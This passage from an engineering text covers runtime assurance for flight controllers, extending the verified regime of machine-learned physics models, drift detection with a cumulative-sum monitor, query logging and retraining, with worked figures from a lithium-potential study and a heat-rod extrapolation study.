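Runtime assurance provides a backup controller. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes an arrangement for aircraft in which a complex function normally flies the aircraft, a monitor checks whether the aircraft is still safe, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if it is not. Engineers then need to prove the reliability of only the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are much easier to analyse than a neural network.

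The monitor can use an error bar, or it can instead measure the danger directly, for example as height above the ground. It has to switch away from the complex function while recovery is still possible. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second. Detection and switching take half a second, or 25 metres, and the pull-up uses another 100. With a safety margin of 30 metres, the monitor has to act at 155 metres, however small the complex function's error bar is.

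Conventional forms of runtime assurance are already in service. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose newer flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s since 2014. It compares the path of a possible pull-up with a terrain map and takes over from the pilot at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not impede" ahead of avoiding collisions, because pilots switch off a system that interferes too often. Neither example monitors a learned model, and runtime assurance around learned flight controllers is still mostly experimental.

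A monitor protects only against dangers that someone thought to measure. The recovery function also has its own verified regime, so a pull-up designed for an undamaged aircraft may fail on a damaged one.

### Widening the verified regime

If alarms keep coming from the same conditions, it may be cheaper to extend the regime than to keep calling the fallback. For a boiling model whose data end at a tube diameter of 16 mm, an engineer could proceed as follows:

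1. Choose conditions just beyond the edge, such as 18 mm tubes.
2. Record the predictions and intervals before running any tests.
3. Measure several points across the relevant pressures and flows, and compare the errors with the intervals.
4. If they agree, extend the regime to 18 mm and no further. Retrain on some of the new measurements and keep the rest for testing.
5. Repeat with wider tubes, and stop if the errors start to grow faster than the error bars.

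Each step needs a fair number of tests. If five independent measurements all lie above their 95% lower limits, the engineer can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of such cases would do so. Raising that 55% to 95%, the full 95/95 standard, again takes 59 measurements, all above their limits.

The lithium study shows the loop working when a quantum calculation can always provide a trusted answer. Podryabinkin and Shapeev trained a potential on crystalline lithium at 450 K, then raised the temperature to 900 K, well above the melting point. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new quantum calculations occurred in the next 100 femtoseconds. A potential trained only at 450 K had a force error of 11.7 eV/Å on the liquid, compared with 0.062 eV/Å for one trained at 900 K.

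Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested a similar loop on a rod that heats up after one end suddenly becomes hot, a problem with an exact solution. They trained two networks on dimensionless times from 0.001 to 0.009, then predicted the temperatures just outside that window. They compared the predictions with the exact solution, added the accepted prediction to the model's history and repeated the process for the next step. One network was recurrent, so it built each prediction on earlier ones. The other was physics-informed, so its training penalised violations of the heat equation. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average temperature.

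| Network | Time 0.0009 | Time 0.0091 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, standard | 0.818 | 0.988 |
| Recurrent, modified | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Physics-informed, standard | 0.604 | 0.969 |
| Physics-informed, modified | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

The modifications build in knowledge of the problem. For example, the recurrent network receives the square root of time because the depth heat reaches in the rod is proportional to it. Its R² was still 0.991 when it stepped forward to a time of 0.0111, but fell to 0.964 when it stepped backward to 0.0006. Heat flow smooths out fine detail, so small errors fade going forward in time and grow going backward. Between times 0.001 and 0.0006, a backward calculation multiplies an error in the 10th wave component of the temperature by about 1.5 and an error in the 30th by about 35. Two predictions equally far from the training window can therefore differ greatly in risk,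 and a distance check would not reveal the difference.

The study supports the loop less strongly than its accuracy suggests. Yadav and colleagues feed the model's own predictions back into it without adding new measurements. They describe adjusting the extrapolation settings against the exact solution until the error is small enough, which an engineer without that solution could not do. They propose carrying the trends in those settings further out, but report tests only where the exact solution is available for comparison. The modified physics-informed network also learned the rod's starting temperature and the heat equation at early times, so its backward test lies between known conditions. The formula printed for the exact solution does not match the stated starting temperature, though this may be a misprint. Neither network has error bars, so the study does not show whether a warning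 would have come before the predictions failed.

### Drift, logs and retraining

A verified regime can also shrink. Input checks and error bars can both miss deposits or wear, so the engineer has to compare predictions with new measurements. A running total detects small, persistent errors well:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here z is the latest error divided by its normal standard deviation, with errors in the dangerous direction counted as positive. If the engineer investigates whenever S exceeds 5, a shift of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about 10 measurements on average. Without a shift, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 measurements. This works for a pump or a heat exchanger, because engineers measure its output all the time. They don't run a working reactor up to its boiling limit to check whether the limit has moved, so they have to check a boiling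 model with indirect evidence, such as inspections of the fuel or laboratory tests on surfaces with similar deposits.

All of these checks depend on a log of every query, whether the prediction was accepted or flagged. The log should contain the inputs, the model version, the prediction and its error bar, the threshold, the action taken and any later measurement. If only flagged predictions are compared with trusted results, users cannot tell how many errors went unflagged, and they have no fair sample for judging the model's accuracy. Chepkasov and colleagues warn of a similar bias when researchers judge a potential on data selected using that same potential.

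Retraining changes a model's predictions everywhere, including where they were already accurate. When Podryabinkin and Shapeev trained their lithium potential on arrangements from 900 K, its force error on the crystal at 300 K was 0.030 eV/Å, almost twice that of a potential trained at 300 K. A retrained model therefore needs to pass the old tests again as well as the new ones. Its error bars also change, so the old threshold may miss more errors or raise more false alarms, and a conformal threshold needs to be recalibrated.
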